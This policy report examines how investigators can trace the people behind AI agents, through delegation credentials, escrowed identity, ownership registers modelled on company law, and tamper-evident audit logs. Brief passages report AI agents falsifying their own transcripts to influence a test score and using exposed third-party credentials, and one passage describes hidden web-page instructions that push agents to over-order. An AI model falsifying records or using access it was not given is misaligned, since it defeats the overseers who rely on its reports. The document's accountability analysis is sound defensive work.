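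The IETF has one working group on Web Bot Auth and a separate one on publishers' preferences about AI (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The September draft is intended to become a standard but is still work in progress. The OAuth group met repeatedly in the autumn to consider what agents require. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it as a standard.

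Newer efforts have had a mixed reception. In an informal vote in Vienna in July, participants favoured a new group on communication between agents by 154 to 51, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Hayes reported in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF did not approve a group on how agents find one another. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on tracing who started an action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held a session on the subject in November. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), concerns the audit records themselves.

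The gap that matters most to investigators is that the credentials agents use while running expire and do not name a durable owner. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed this out in Vienna and asked whether the planned work would supply one or assume that another group had done so. Thomas Hardjono asked a similar question about designating who is legally liable, and said the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes record no answer to either question.

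### A purchasing agent hires another agent

Suppose a dental practice tells its purchasing agent to buy 40 boxes of gloves for no more than £300. The purchasing agent hires another company's sourcing agent, which orders 400 boxes from a shop for £3,000. The practice refuses to pay.

The shop has an order, a delivery address, payment details and a signature that leads to the sourcing company's web address. It can verify the signature and check the payment with the payment company, but it cannot verify that the practice asked for anything, because anyone could have typed in the practice's address. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would have to follow records held by several organisations.

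| Record | Who holds it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order | The shop | The sourcing company's web address and, if the signature covers the contents, the quantity |
| Log of the job | The sourcing company | Which run placed the order, and what the purchasing agent had asked for |
| Payment for the job | The sourcing company's bank | The account that paid for the sourcing agent |
| Account and run records | The platform hosting the purchasing agent | The practice's account and the particular run |
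| Original instruction | The practice or its platform | Whether the practice asked for 40 boxes or 400 |

The route is fragile because it depends on records from the shop, the sourcing company and the platform. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of still holding the necessary records, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

Delegation credentials would shorten it. The practice would sign a permission for gloves costing up to £300, the purchasing agent would issue a permission no broader than the practice's, and the sourcing agent would attach both to the order. The shop could then reject a £3,000 order before sending anything. It would also have its own copy of the practice's permission, so an investigator could go directly to the practice even if the sourcing company had deleted its logs. The shop would still need a reason to trust whoever vouched for the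 practice's key, since otherwise the sourcing company could invent a client.

Web Bot Auth lets the sourcing agent's signature cover one from the purchasing agent, which is evidence that both contributed to the request. Meunier and Major specify that this does not express delegation or consent.

### When refusing unidentified agents helps

A fraudster has no reason to volunteer an identifier. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and they acknowledge that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another. They also warn sites against drawing conclusions from a missing signature.

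A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits a day, including 10,000 from agents, and 100 of the agent visits are fraudulent. If nine in ten honest agents sign and no fraudulent ones do, 1,090 agent visits remain unsigned. About 9 per cent of these are fraudulent, compared with 1 per cent of all agent visits. A missing signature would therefore be a useful clue if the site could tell agent visits from the 90,000 human ones. If it cannot, the fraudulent share rises only from 0.10 per cent of all visits to 0.11 per cent of unsigned ones.

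A site often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent or a person. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, points out that some agents work inside a customer's own browser or app session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. A site that turns away unsigned agents may encourage them to pass as people. Chan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions.

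Refusal is therefore more promising for particular actions than for visits in general. A bank or cloud company can require every applicant, human or agent, to name a responsible person before it opens an account or rents out a server. Loosemore would also limit the action itself, for example with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. These limits protect a service even when its operator can't tell who is controlling the agent or account.

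Whether a fraudster complies depends on the alternatives. Let V be the expected gain from using a service that requires identification, and A the gain from the best alternative that does not. If p is the chance that the identifier leads back to the fraudster and F is the cost of getting caught, identification is worthwhile only when

V − A > p × F

When a single shop refuses unidentified agents, A is almost as large as V, and the fraudster goes elsewhere. If all the major card networks or cloud companies refuse them, A falls sharply. But a false name brings p close to zero, so widespread refusal would also increase demand for false names. It would achieve little unless somebody checked that the named owner was real.

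Identifiers help most when an inattentive operator's agent makes a mistake through ordinary channels. They would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI's agents were working from a third party's machine. Even if OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its own network, requests from that machine would not have carried the signature.

### Privacy and escrowed identity

An agent's requests can reveal a lot about the person it serves. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and lets them get to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would reveal much less. If the agent used the same identifier at every site, companies could combine what they knew about that person.

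Chan and colleagues raise a related concern about the companies that deploy agents. These companies already see much of what their customers' agents do, and they or governments could use that information for surveillance. If important services accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use one of those companies even if it kept excessive logs.

Keeping a person's identity out of the public identifier helps protect their privacy. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or role rather than an individual. A platform could give each site a different code for the same customer, so that each site could block an abuser but could not match its records with another site's. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* proposes private tokens issued by sites that already know a person through a login or past purchases. But if nobody can ever connect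 a token to a person, investigators cannot use it to trace who is behind an agent.

Escrow is meant to preserve that connection without making it public. A trusted organisation checks the person's identity, issues a pseudonymous credential and keeps the name separately. Shops see only the credential, and the organisation discloses the name when a court orders it to. Car number plates work in a similar way. Chan and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for investigations of specific users, in which anyone seeking identifiable information would have to show a compelling need, get a third party's approval, or both.

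A cryptographic group signature scheme can strengthen the arrangement. Any enrolled member can sign, and a shop can verify that a member signed without learning which one. A designated opener can identify the signer. The opener's key can also be divided among, for example, a court, a regulator and a privacy body, so that at least two of them must cooperate to use it. This would prevent a single corrupt official or burglary from exposing every signer's identity.

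Escrow addresses worries about shops and advertisers well, but worries about governments less well, because it depends on the standard that courts apply. It also creates a valuable target for thieves. These drawbacks are easier to justify for large payments or server rentals than for reading a news page, and Chan and colleagues argue that more information should be collected when the risk is higher. They cite the US commodities regulator, which collects identifying details from traders above a certain size. Whoever holds the names must also keep them for as long as a claim might arise, even after the agent has stopped and its operator has gone.

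## Verifying the person behind an agent: lessons from shell companies

An organisation that keeps owners' names in escrow can help a court only if the names are real. Governments have struggled for decades to establish who owns companies, because a company, like an agent, can sign contracts and hold money while its owner stays hidden. Most proposals for registering agents borrow from company law, so the history of company registers is a fair guide to how agent registers might fail.

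### Proposals to register agents

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company that is accountable for all its actions. Or it could make the agent itself a legal person that can sue and be sued, like a company, and that has assets a court can seize.

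Courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and a principal is usually liable only for acts the agent had actual or apparent authority to perform. Those limits are hard to apply when the agent's only instruction is to make $1 million. Giving the agent legal personhood avoids that problem, but a plaintiff who wins a judgment against an agent with no assets cannot collect anything.

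*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how registering agents would work. A public record would show where to serve legal papers meant for an agent. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, much as banks must check that a business opening an account is registered. A regulator could then shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration, without having to find the computer it ran on. If agents became legal persons, they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

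Hadfield counts it as a strength of company registration that a claimant can sue without tracking down the shareholders. This works when the business is solvent. In a fraud, the money has often already gone from the company to its owner, so the investigator needs the owner's name, which is not on the register.

Other schemes are voluntary. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry, designed at a workshop in August, that would hold the names of agents' owners in escrow. Counterparties could decide how much to check, and the scheme could start without new legislation. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes three tiers of registration. The lowest gives an agent a unique number, the middle one adds a fuller record and some legal protection, and the highest requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claimants. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that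 people own but agents run. It argues that the state does not need to work out which programs make up an agent if it knows whose assets are at stake.

Little of this is law. Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that most agents probably fall outside it. The paper also describes a Vietnamese draft law that would give software an electronic identity that could be linked to its owner. Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a bill for companies run by agents.

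### Delaware's draft law

The most detailed text comes from Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered. Spotlight Delaware reports that a state committee studying AI in business proposed a temporary testing ground for "artificial intelligence companies". In a Fortune commentary (2026), supporters argue that a legal entity makes an agent's conduct traceable. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) attributes the commentary to Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, which is leading the project with the state.

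TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by 19 November.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would have an AI agent manage a company owned by a single member. The member would have to supply enough capital for the business and add more when necessary, and a creditor could enforce that duty. In return, the member would not be liable for the company's debts merely as its owner. The member would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it trade outside its stated purpose.

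The draft assigns much of the identification work to a registered agent, meaning a human-run business that accepts legal papers for companies. The registered agent would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 ordinary companies as clients, and could not just forward mail. It would keep the contact details of a human representative and follow state rules on verifying identities. The company would have five days to tell the registered agent of any change. Anyone who signed a filing would do so under penalty of perjury. A person who lost money by relying on a false filing could claim damages from those responsible who knew it was false.

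Counterparties would get some protection too, because before dealing with them the company would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, its registration number and where to complain.

But that owner would itself be a company. During the test, only an entity formed in Delaware could apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. The human representative could be an employee or a hired lawyer. The draft requires the application form to ask about the applicant's key personnel, but does not require it to ask about beneficial owners. The state could share application records with other agencies and with grand juries, but not with the public. A defrauded customer might therefore learn that an AI company belongs to a Delaware holding company, but have to go to court to learn more.

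### How a company hides its owner

A shell company exists legally but has little or no business of its own. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* notes that shell companies can hold bank accounts, own property and sue, and that people often use them legitimately, such as to hold a building or prepare a merger. They become a problem for investigators when nobody can trace them to their beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls them.

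A case from 2009 shows the usual methods. Thai authorities searched a cargo plane in Bangkok and found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. SP Trading, a New Zealand company, had leased the plane. Its director was a woman who worked at a Burger King in Auckland, and its shareholder was another company. GT Group, a formation agent, supplied both. Formation agents set up companies for customers and often provide an address and people to sign the papers.

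The woman was a nominee director. A nominee is a real person with a real passport, whose name goes on the public record while somebody else gives the orders. The true arrangement is usually recorded in a private contract or power of attorney, kept in a lawyer's or formation agent's files. Nominee shareholders work the same way. The public record may therefore be accurate without showing who owns or controls the company.

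Layers of companies slow an investigation. Suppose company A owns an agent, company B in a second country owns A, and company C in a third country owns B. An investigator has to ask about them in order, because each answer reveals where to send the next request. If each request takes six months, identifying the person behind C takes a year and a half. That person can add another company to the chain in an afternoon, and the agent's logs may be gone before the investigator finishes.

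Ownership thresholds leave another gap. Many registers set the threshold at more than 25 per cent of a company, so five relatives who own a fifth each need not be listed on the basis of their shares. The rules generally also cover anyone who controls a company by other means, but an outsider can seldom prove that the relatives have agreed to act together.

Formation agents usually know more about who is behind a company than the register shows, since somebody has to instruct and pay them. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue that compliance with transparency rules therefore depends mainly on these firms rather than on governments. Even if a country passes a good law, the firms that apply it may carry on as before.

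### Asking for anonymous companies

The three researchers tested this by pretending to be customers. Their original *Global Shell Games* paper reports more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. *Global Shell Games* (2014), on the Global Anticorruption Blog, explains that they and their assistants used 21 fictitious identities. The supposed customers were mostly consultants who wanted a company and valued confidentiality. The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. Some senders came from low-risk countries, some had profiles suggesting corruption or terrorist financing, and some offered extra money or mentioned the international rules.

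International standards required providers to establish who the customer was. The researchers took this to mean asking for a certified copy of an identity document. In 48 per cent of replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent the provider did not ask for any identity document.

Providers in rich countries did worse than those in poorer countries, and the gap with tax havens was even wider. This surprised many people, because rich countries had written the standards and spent years pressing small islands to adopt them. The pressure seems to have worked on the islands, but formation agents in the United States had no general legal duty to identify the owners of the companies they set up.

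*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary by the same researchers, reports that offering to pay a premium made providers less likely to comply. Emails that suggested corruption also reduced compliance, though they got fewer replies. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

The experiment measured only what providers asked for by email, and some might have demanded a passport before completing a sale. The 48 per cent figure applies only to replies, since providers who never answered may have been cautious or merely busy. It also dates from 2011 and 2012. The team sent a second round of emails in 2020 and 2021, which Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared with changes in the rules.

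A determined criminal needs only one careless provider, so even a much lower failure rate would leave good odds of finding one. If 48 per cent of replies come from providers that skip proper checks, and the replies are independent, five replies give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one such provider. If the share fell to 5 per cent, twenty replies would still give a 64 per cent chance. An AI agent could send the emails and sort the answers for almost nothing.

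### Beneficial ownership registers

Many governments now require companies to report their beneficial owners to a central register. The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Under the March 2022 revision, authorities should have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date ownership information through a register or an equally efficient alternative. Countries must also take steps against the misuse of nominees, for example by making them disclose whom they act for. The standard does not require countries to give the public access to ownership information.

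The United States nearly created a comprehensive federal register of company owners, then abandoned most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their owners to the Treasury's financial crime unit, which expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025, the Treasury issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, and they need not report American owners. The exemption matters for Delaware's proposal because it would cover a Delaware holding company that owned an AI company. Delaware's ordinary certificate for a limited liability company (LLC) doesn't name the owners either.

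Britain, by contrast, has tightened its checks. It opened a public register in 2016 but for years accepted almost anything people entered. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners supposedly under two years old. The first person convicted of a false filing, Kevin Brewer, had registered a company in the name of the government minister Vince Cable to show how easy it was. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and owners have had to verify their identity, while existing ones had a one-year transition period. They can verify directly with the government or through a supervised firm such as an accountant.

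Identity verification would have caught the infants and the false filing in Cable's name, but not the director of SP Trading, who was a real person. The check establishes that the named person exists and agreed to the filing, but an investigator wants to know whether that person controls the company.

In the EU, the argument has mainly been about who can see the registers. EU law required them to be open to everyone until the Court of Justice ruled on 22 November 2022 that this interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaigners against money laundering, and anyone likely to do business with a company who wants to avoid a link to such crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to apply these provisions.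 The directive also lets the bodies that run the registers inspect a company's premises to check what it has reported.

| Register | Who checks the entry | Who can see it | Time to report changes | Consequence of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Nobody routinely; the company declares its owners | Authorities and, with consent, some banks | 30 days | Fines and up to two years in prison |
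| UK | The government or a supervised firm checks identity, but not control | Anyone, apart from some private details | 14 days | Fines, and up to two years in prison if deliberate |
| EU, under the 2024 rules | National registers, which may inspect premises | Authorities, regulated firms and people with a legitimate interest | 28 days, from July 2027 | Each country sets its penalties |
| Delaware's draft for AI companies | The registered agent, under state rules | Anyone can see the owning entity's name; only officials can see the application | 5 days, to the registered agent | Perjury, and damages from those who knew |

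Public access and official checks catch different kinds of false entries. Global Witness could find the infants because anyone could download the British data. In a closed register, the same errors might have gone unnoticed for years. But outsiders mostly find entries that look absurd. A plausible nominee will pass unless someone with legal powers asks to see the private contract or follows the payments.

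### Companies without a human member

A register of owners assumes that every company ultimately has a human one. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows a company to have none. The method uses an LLC, whose members can arrange its affairs largely as they like through a private operating agreement:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement requires the company to act on the decisions of a particular piece of software.
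3. The person transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns as a member, and nobody replaces them.

The company would still have its name, bank account and right to sue, but software would make its decisions. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, however, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. For states where that fails, Bayern suggests forming two LLCs, making each the sole member of the other, and then resigning from both. Each LLC would then have a member, but no human would own either.

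Lynn LoPucki extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), claiming that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such a company could move its registration if one government objected. States compete for incorporation fees, which discourages any of them from acting alone. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which had no human in charge. LoPucki expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is a particular advantage.

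Other lawyers doubt that the method works. Matthew Scherer has argued that it misreads the LLC statutes. On this view, the 90-day rule exists to give a company time to recover when its last member dies, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as permission for a company to run forever without members. It is also unclear who could agree to or enforce the operating agreement once the last member resigns. Delaware's ordinary LLC law dissolves a company with no members unless a new one joins within a set period. Courts could treat two companies that own each other as a sham.

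There are also practical obstacles. GovTech reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process. *The Agent Economy* (2026) likewise maintains that agents using shell companies or trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. But Bayern's method begins with a human, so these obstacles apply more to an agent that tries to form a company itself than to a person who forms one for it and then leaves.

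Delaware's draft for AI companies would block both of Bayern's routes in their simple form. It dissolves an AI company that has no member and forbids one AI company from being the member of another. It doesn't expressly forbid an AI company from owning the ordinary LLC that owns it. The state committee could refuse such an applicant during the test, but a permanent law would need to address this circular ownership directly.

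LoPucki's point about ignorance seems the most important for investigators, because it holds whoever wins the legal argument. Someone who wants software to run a company can remain its member, sign whatever the statute requires and otherwise leave the software to run it, acting as the software's nominee. No register now in use would allow an investigator to distinguish this company from one with an inattentive owner.

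### Applying this to agents

Registers work best when an intermediary must verify the owner and is penalized for failing to. Delaware's draft partly meets this standard. A registered agent that repeatedly ignored the rules could lose the right to do business, but a person harmed by a false filing could recover damages only from someone who knew it was false. A registered agent that never checked would therefore avoid those damages. Liability for failing to make reasonable checks would give registered agents a reason to verify owners.

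A regulator could also enforce such a duty cheaply by adapting the emails that Findley and colleagues sent. It could apply to agent registries with invented owners and publish the results for each registry. This would measure what staff do in practice rather than what a written policy requires of them. Since citing the law had no significant effect on formation agents but money did, the penalty for failing should exceed what a careless registry gains in fees.

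A duty to update the register matters at least as much for agents as for companies. Someone may sell an agent along with its accounts and customers, and investigators relying on the old entry would then go to the wrong person. The former owner has a good reason to report the sale if the law keeps them liable until the register changes.

The comparison with companies fails because nobody needs permission to create an agent. A company exists only once a government office has accepted its papers, which a formation agent often files. A person can download a model and start an agent on a private computer without dealing with either. The nearest equivalents to formation agents are businesses that an agent needs later and that can require a verified owner, such as banks, cloud hosts, model providers and regulated cryptocurrency exchanges. An agent that runs on its owner's hardware and takes payment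 in cryptocurrency may avoid them for a long time.

Copying is a harder problem because company registers are designed for occasional changes. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as for those that last 20 years. Delaware's five-day deadline is strict for a company, but 720 ten-minute agent runs could take place one after another in that time, so a register of individual copies would always be out of date.

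It would be more practical to register the owner than each copy, and to make the owner answer for every copy that uses their credentials. The owner would then need a quick way to report stolen credentials. The platform hosting the copies would need to keep its own list of them, since the register would no longer show which copy acted.

Bonds and minimum capital have to follow the same logic. A $10,000 bond may be adequate for one agent, but after ten doublings there are 1,024 copies and less than $10 for each. If n copies can each owe customers up to v at any one time, a bond B covers the worst case only when

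n × v ≤ B

With a limit of $500 per copy, a $10,000 bond covers 20 copies. A payment company could enforce a total limit across all of an owner's agents without counting them, as long as they all paid through it.

Blycha and colleagues propose that services refuse any agent that cannot prove its registration. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on the proportion of agents registered, and argue for requiring registration from the start, before large numbers of unregistered agents are in use. Company registers suggest that the benefit also depends on whether registries check the owner. If some registries sell entries without checking, services that accept every registry will admit the agents they meant to refuse, because those agents will have valid registrations.

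## Keeping records that will stand as evidence

An investigator can use a registry with reliable names to find out whom to summon, but proving what that person's agent did requires records made at the time. US federal courts, for example, generally accept a business record that someone made at or near the time of the event as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that it is untrustworthy. An operator who starts logging after the first complaint has no such record of the events that led to it.

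Ordinary software logs exist mainly to help engineers fix faults. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a log that contains "payment executed" with no link to whoever approved it. An investigator could use this log to prove that money moved, but not that anyone had authorised the payment.

### What one record should contain

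The sourcing agent described earlier bought 400 boxes of gloves for a dental practice that wanted 40. A full record of that order would have eight items.

| Item | In the glove order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time to the millisecond, and a running number | Which of two events came first |
| Agent and model version | The run, the software version and the exact model | Whether other agents share the fault |
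| Authorising person or rule | The practice's permission, with its £300 limit | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Input | The purchasing agent's message and the web pages read | Whether the mistake arrived from outside |
| Tool call | The order as sent, for 400 boxes | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | The shop's reply and order number | What actually happened |
| Funds moved | £3,000, the account and the payment reference | Which bank entry matches the order |
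| Counterparty | The shop's web address and account | Whom to ask for the other half of the evidence |

The record has to include the exact model version and settings, because nobody can rerun the step without them. A general model name isn't enough, since providers often sell access under one name and later switch it to a newer model. The recorded input also has to include the content the agent read, since an address alone may be useless. For example, a web page could contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to order ten times as much, and its owner could remove them the next day.

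The recorded result of an action shows whether the agent completed it or only attempted it. For example, an agent that gets no reply may send the same order three times, and the shop may have accepted one or all three.

An agent's authority is hard to record because its permissions can change while it works. A person may approve an extra step, or a permission may expire. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose logging each change so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. Two of their sample records, though only placeholders, happen to show why this matters. In one, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 under a permission to write to the calendar. In the other, which has the same job number and user, the user grants that permission at 10:02. An auditor who found this in a real log would have to ask what permission the agent was relying on at 10:00.

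The sample record of an action has no fields for the model version, the result or any money moved, so all three would need to be added to record purchases. Logs should leave out working passwords and keys, because a log full of them attracts thieves and a reference number is enough to identify the credential.

### Records outside the agent's reach

The operator's transcript is the fullest record and the easiest to alter. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts to influence a test score, and an operator facing a lawsuit has a stronger motive to falsify one.

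Altering a transcript is risky when others hold records of the same events. Suppose the operator's transcript shows the model proposing 40 boxes, but the model provider's log of the same call shows 400. One of the two is wrong, and the provider has little reason to invent the larger number. The host can confirm that the agent was running and which addresses it contacted, though encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to log each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

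The weight an outside party's record deserves depends on who could have changed it and what they stood to gain. The shop wants its £3,000, so its log of a 400-box order needs support from a signature or the payment company. A bank that collects the same small fee either way provides stronger evidence. But none of these outside parties knows why the agent ordered 400 boxes, so an investigator still needs the operator's transcript.

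An operator can fairly easily keep its own copy of the log out of the agent's reach by sending each record to a separate account that allows new entries but not deletions. This does not protect the log from an operator who controls both accounts.

Investigators also need to be able to match records kept in different places. Suppose an agent sends a shop ten requests a second, and the shop's clock may be up to two seconds fast or slow. An entry in the agent's log could then match any of about 40 requests in the shop's log. A shared identifier in both logs shows which one it is. An agent avoiding scrutiny could omit the identifier or copy another agent's, so the shop should also assign its own number to each request and return it with the reply.

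### Making changes detectable

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. If someone changes 40 to 400 in an order, the hash changes completely, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different order with the original hash. Investigators already use hashes to show that their copy of a disk matches the original. Since 2017, US federal court rules have let a qualified person certify such a match in writing, usually without having to testify.

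A hash stored beside a record gives little protection, because whoever changes the record can compute a new one. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything before it. If rᵢ is record number i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where the two bars mean joining the previous hash to the new record. Altering record 500 changes hash 500 and every later one. But an operator with the whole log can recompute them, and for a million short records a laptop needs a few seconds at most. Only somebody who kept a hash from before the change can detect the forgery.

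An outside witness makes it possible to detect later changes to the operator's log. At regular intervals, the operator sends the log's latest hash to an independent organisation, which adds the time, signs it and keeps a copy. The hash does not reveal the log's contents. A year of hourly hashes is 8,760 hashes, or about 280 kilobytes. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent without being detected, so an agent that makes large payments may need an interval of a minute or less.

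A chain is inefficient for checking a single record. To check that record 500 belongs to a chain of a million, an expert would need all the later records or, if the chain was built from hashes of the records, about 32 megabytes of hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. The operator repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash remains, called the root, which the witness signs.

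With eight records, proving that record 3 is in the tree takes three extra hashes: that of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The expert hashes record 3, combines it with these in order and checks that the answer equals the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so for n records the number needed is

log₂ n, rounded up

A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a million records need 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. This lets the operator prove a single order to the glove shop without revealing any other customer's business.

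A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs and send the root of one to a regulator's witness and the root of the other to a bank's. The witnesses would notice if they compared roots. If one log service might be corrupt, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several and checking that they agree.

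### False entries and missing ones

These methods show that a record has not changed since the witness signed the root, but they don't show that it was true when the software wrote it. A tool result that an agent invented would still get a valid hash, a place in the tree and a correct 640-byte proof.

Omissions are even harder to detect. If records are numbered in sequence, an auditor can tell when someone has removed one from the middle of a log, but not when the software never logged an action. An operator could also run a second copy of the agent with logging turned off.

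The best protection against omissions is to record each action before the agent can take it. The agent has no passwords or payment keys. It sends each request to a gateway, a separate program that writes the record, adds the credential and forwards the request. An agent that bypasses the gateway cannot spend the operator's money, though it may still act with credentials from elsewhere. OpenAI's agents used some credentials that were already exposed on the public web, and a gateway holding only OpenAI's own keys would not have recorded their use.

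Outside records can reveal some of the actions missing from an agent's log. If a bank statement lists 212 payments and the log lists 209, three payments need explaining, however strong the log's cryptography is. This comparison is impossible if the outside party kept no records.

### Hardware attestation

An intact log may still come from the wrong program. Hardware attestation is a way of checking which software produced it. The method depends on a processor with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. Designs differ, but the steps are roughly these:

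1. When the recording software starts, the processor computes a hash of it.
2. The software creates a key pair for signing records and passes the public key to the processor.
3. An outside verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the software's hash, the public key and the random number together.
5. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software's hash with that of a version it trusts.

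From then on, any record validly signed with the new key came from that software, as long as the key has not leaked.

Attestation shows the verifier which program ran, but somebody still has to examine that program, because attestation will certify a faulty program too. An attested program will also sign any false data that another program gives it. Attesting the agent's software does not cover a model that runs on the provider's computers, which would need its own attestation.

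Physical access is a more serious weakness in a criminal case. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. An operator with such a key could sign a statement that approved software was running when it was not. The attestation is therefore stronger evidence if the machine was in a cloud company's building than if it was in the suspect's office. The same caution applies to the tee_hee_he experiment, whose developers relied on a sealed Intel processor to show that they could not act as the agent.

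A missing attestation can also be informative. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording its absence in the log. If an agent's software normally supplies an attestation but did not for the hour of a disputed payment, an investigator knows to examine that hour.

### The IETF audit architecture

Mirja Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Henk Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, combine these techniques for agents that work across several companies. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user cannot tell which of the three agents is at fault.

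The design has four types of record. Interaction records show what the user asked for and approved. Delegation records show what each agent allowed the next to do. Action records show what took effect at the airline, and authorisation transition records show how permissions changed along the way. If the agency's agent passed on a limit to cheap fares and the airline's agent booked business class anyway, the delegation and action records would together show that the airline was at fault.

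Each participant writes its own records, and no central body watches the whole job. Every record carries the job's trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it, so an auditor can reconstruct the chain of events. An auditing service separate from the agent signs the records and registers them in a transparency log, which is an append-only Merkle-tree log. Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which helps to show that a record is authentic, from the transparency log, which shows that the record existed at the time its owner claims.

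The September version of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a draft that first came out in May, adds an option in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this places more trust in the operator than an independent store would. But it helps an investigator by giving the counterparty a copy that the operator cannot delete.

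The draft acknowledges that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. Collusion is quite realistic in fraud. A hidden operator who ran every agent in a chain could produce a complete and consistent set of false records that only an outsider, such as a bank, could contradict.

The draft has little formal standing. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it. Kühlewind had intended the session to lead to a working group and expected about 100 people, but the IETF declined it on 6 July. In late June, while that request was pending, the IETF's list of proposed sessions, *BOF Requests*, already showed three other meetings on agents as approved, including those on communication and discovery.

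### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct logging duties, which apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, which is roughly the operator. The provider may be a different company from the one running the model.

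None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and consumer credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

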